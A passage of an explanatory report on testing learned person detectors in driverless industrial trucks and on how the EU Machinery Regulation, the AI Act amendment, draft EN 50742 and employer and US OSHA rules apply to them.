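Comparison with real trials limits what simulation can prove. If a detector finds everyone in a million simulated encounters, its miss rate in the simulator is below three in a million. If the company then repeats 200 of those scenes in a real hall and the detector again finds everyone, the real trials show only that it misses fewer than 1.5% of people. To claim a lower miss rate, the company has to argue that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the detector fail. This is hard to show for a cause nobody knows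 yet, such as the way a certain vest reflects a headlight.

Simulation is more convincing as a way to find failures. When a detector misses a person in simulation, engineers can stage the same scene in the hall. If the detector fails there too, they have found a real fault, however unrealistic the rest of the simulation is. Hardware delays still require real tests because simulators reproduce them poorly. The new IEC draft adds binding rules for creating and checking the models that manufacturers use in these simulations.

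### Testing again after an update

With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate their tests on those, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any image. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another. If a supplier adds images of people in fire protection suits, the new model may detect people in those suits but begin to miss people who kneel.

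A company can reduce the work by recording the sensor data from its 3,000 encounters and running each new version of the detector on the recordings. It should compare the results for each person as well as the total. If the new version finds 40 people whom the old one missed and misses 10 whom the old one found, the total has improved, but those 10 may all be mechanics working under a conveyor.

Recorded tests lose value with repeated use. Once engineers have seen which encounters a model misses, they will adjust the next version until it passes, and a perfect score is then weak evidence that the model will detect new people. So the company needs to test every version on some encounters the developers have not seen. It also has to remeasure the truck's reaction time for each version, as it must after a security patch.

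The detector may need new tests even if its software stays the same. IEC warns that small changes in objects or surroundings can go unnoticed and still seriously affect detection. It requires manufacturers to define how to check whether the training data already cover such a change. A warehouse that tests the detector on new vests, as suggested earlier, could also test it after installing new lamps or shelving.

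## What the law requires of manufacturers and employers

Standards such as ISO 13849-1 describe how to build a safe machine, but nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, the main law for manufacturers will soon be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. A truck sold before that date stays under the old rules and may be in use for another 20 years.

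The regulation sets goals in its Annex III and mostly leaves the methods to the manufacturer. If a manufacturer chooses to follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

### How the legal text covers the four failures

Point 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", covers changes to software, data and signals. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption.

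Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Hardware faults and logic errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a dangerous way, even while it is learning.

| Failure | Point 1.1.9 | Point 1.2.1 |
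|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | Only if corrupted software or data caused it | In general terms, through the rules on faults and logic errors |
| Network fault | Yes, if it corrupts safety-critical data | Yes, expressly for wireless control |
| Overloaded computer | Only if corruption caused it | In general terms, through the rule on protective devices |
| Attack | Yes, if it alters software, data or signals | Yes, if it is reasonably foreseeable |

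The regulation's wording applies least clearly to wrong detections. A detector that misses a kneeling mechanic may be running exactly as its developers built it, so a manufacturer could argue that the detector's logic contains no error. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because point 1.2.1 also requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations, whatever the cause. But the regulation doesn't specify how often a detector may miss someone. It also accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every goal, in which case the machine must come as close as possible.

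Point 1.2.6 adds a broader rule for network faults. An interruption of the connection, its return, or its fluctuation "in whatever manner" must not lead to a hazardous situation. This wording is broad enough to cover varying delays. The regulation does not mention overloaded computers, but a detector whose results arrive too late is no longer fully effective, so the machine has to stop. In practice, the manufacturer will need something like the deadline monitor described earlier.

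An attack that uses a printed pattern on a vest does not alter the software or data, so point 1.1.9 offers little protection against it. Point 1.2.1 applies if the attack was reasonably foreseeable, which a court may have to decide.

Driverless trucks must also work in an enclosed zone, carry devices intended to detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A remote supervisor may only stop the truck, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its surroundings, directly or through a camera.

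The rules on starting address the mistake at Ottogi SF, where a worker restarted a robot while a colleague was still in the danger zone. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get out or stop it from starting.

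### Tampering and the draft standard EN 50742

The machine must show which safety software it has installed and collect evidence of every intervention in that software, including authorised ones. The log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years. After an accident, an authority could use the log to check, for example, whether someone had changed the truck's stored deceleration.

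Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. If some tasks require a machine to run with a guard open, the machine must have a lockable mode in which it moves only under reduced risk and only while the worker holds down a control.

The draft standard EN 50742 is meant to show manufacturers how to meet the rules on corruption. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, describes the draft. The manufacturer lists the software, data and interfaces that matter for safety, and estimates how likely an attack on them is to succeed. Each safety function then gets a level from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, for a highly probable attack. Manufacturers who already use IEC 62443 can follow that series instead.

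If the safety control system detects altered data, the machine has to enter a safe state. IBF Solutions lists checksums as one way to detect manipulation, but an ordinary checksum does not stop forgery, as an earlier section showed.

The standard may not be ready by 20 January, when the legal requirements take effect regardless. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting in April, publication was due in October 2026. On 5 October, IBF Solutions reported that the final draft was still in its last vote. After publication, the Commission must also cite the standard before manufacturers can rely on it for the presumption of conformity. Several position papers had included requests to delay the legal requirements to bring them into line with the Cyber Resilience Act, but in April the Commission did not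 foresee a delay.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, whether or not a flaw in them could injure anyone. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now report both severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. As adopted in 2024, the act applies in full from 11 December 2027, almost eleven months after the Machinery Regulation. The first European standard to support it came out on 18 November 2026.

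### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

Most manufacturers assess their own machines and sign a declaration, but for six categories they must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six. Most are conventional, such as lifts for repairing vehicles. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another, quoted in an overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), covers machines with a safety system of this kind built in. For those machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

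The regulation does not define "self-evolving" behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a typical person detector. Such a detector learns during development, and its maker then freezes it, so it changes in use only when someone installs an update.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it is, because the behaviour evolved during training. It says the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which freezing the model does not remove. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from this reading.

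The wording of the regulation gives more support to the opposite view, that only models that keep learning count. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that might arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, and a frozen detector has no such evolution. But on that reading, compulsory assessment would apply to hardly any products, because point 1.2.1 already forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazard. That makes it very difficult to sell a safety component that keeps learning while in use near people. The purpose of the rule therefore supports Intertek's view. A frozen detector can miss people for reasons its developers never noticed, which is a good reason to have an outsider check it.

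No Commission guidance has settled the question. The Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) shows that a 41-member subgroup was working on AI-powered safety functions for the official guide to the regulation, with draft texts due by 12 January 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the chapters on corruption, restraint systems, vibration and overhead power lines had been approved, but that the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the AI drafts. The official guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still read the regulation differently.

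The dispute over whether frozen models are self-evolving matters less for a detector that a supplier sells separately, because another list in the regulation includes protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard exists yet for learned person detectors, so the supplier would probably need a notified body either way.

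Whether frozen models count matters much more for a truck manufacturer who builds a detector into the truck. If they do, a notified body has to assess the detector; otherwise, the manufacturer can probably assess it itself. Until the question is settled, the cautious course is to involve a notified body.

### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. These rules were going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

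*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of that arrangement. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

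Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with them, authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding requirements for machinery. This may not help much at first, because the AI Act standards are late too. The legislators gave that delay as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

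The legislators wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. The earlier arrangement was less cumbersome than this suggests, because a machinery body could check the AI Act's requirements itself without becoming a full notified body for AI, according to sheets the notified bodies wrote before the change. Manufacturers would still have had to follow two sets of rules.

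Trade unions opposed the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift with an AI system that brakes when a collision is imminent. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the driver brakes manually just in time. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

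Ståhl and Romani object that clear rules have been replaced by rules nobody has seen yet, and that the new ones may be weaker. They argue that standards cannot fill the gap because they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to show how it will carry over each safeguard.

The point about a temporary gap is weaker than it looks, because the same regulation also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed under the AI Act, so workers' loss of that year results from the postponement rather than from machinery's move to another law.

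They also go too far in writing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Point 1.2.1 requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems in these machines must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. In the forklift example, such a record might show whether the system had detected anything.

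However, the record would be of limited use to the driver. The regulation reserves it for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and gives drivers and safety representatives no access to it. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, the forklift might not have to keep the record at all. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation also has no detailed rules on training data. The unions therefore have good reason to watch the delegated acts.

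The meaning of "self-evolving" could also affect those new requirements. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. A built-in detector that does not need assessment by a notified body might therefore not be covered by the delegated acts either.

### Employers' duties

The Machinery Regulation applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers. It lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who install or use machines, as long as these rules do not require modifications that conflict with the regulation. Most employer duties come from two EU directives, which each member state has turned into national law.

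The framework directive of 1989 (89/391/EEC) makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work. They must assess the risks, including when they choose equipment, and deal with them at source where they can. They must also inform, train and consult their workers. For a truck with a learned detector, the assessment should cover the site's own vests, lighting and shelving, because the manufacturer may never have tested the detector with them. A CE mark on the truck does not replace this assessment.

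The directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) is more specific. If safety depends on how a machine is installed, a competent person has to inspect it before its first use, and again after events such as a modification or an accident. Employers must set traffic rules for areas where vehicles move. They must also keep people on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates or, if the work requires people there, take measures to prevent injuries. An employer who bypasses a scanner to speed up production would struggle to show compliance with either directive.

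An employer can take on the manufacturer's duties by making a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain additional protective measures. Suppose a warehouse fits a truck with its own retrained detector, which misses more people than the original, and then has to add a laser scanner and alter the safety controller to connect it. The warehouse would probably count as the manufacturer of the modified truck and have to assess it as a manufacturer must.

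### The United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU Machinery Regulation, and a manufacturer can sell an industrial robot there without a declaration of conformity. Federal safety law mainly binds employers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its binding rules on machine guarding and lockout cover them.

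Robot standards such as ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, are voluntary, but OSHA may use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. To enforce the general duty, the agency must also show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce that hazard.

This approach works reasonably well for familiar dangers, such as a robot that someone restarts while a colleague is inside its work area. It is less suited to a detector that misses people in certain postures, because the employer may not know about the weakness and usually cannot inspect the model. The supplier could find the weakness more easily, but OSHA's general duty does not apply to a supplier whose own employees are not at risk. After a collision, an injured worker may be able to sue the supplier for selling a defective product.
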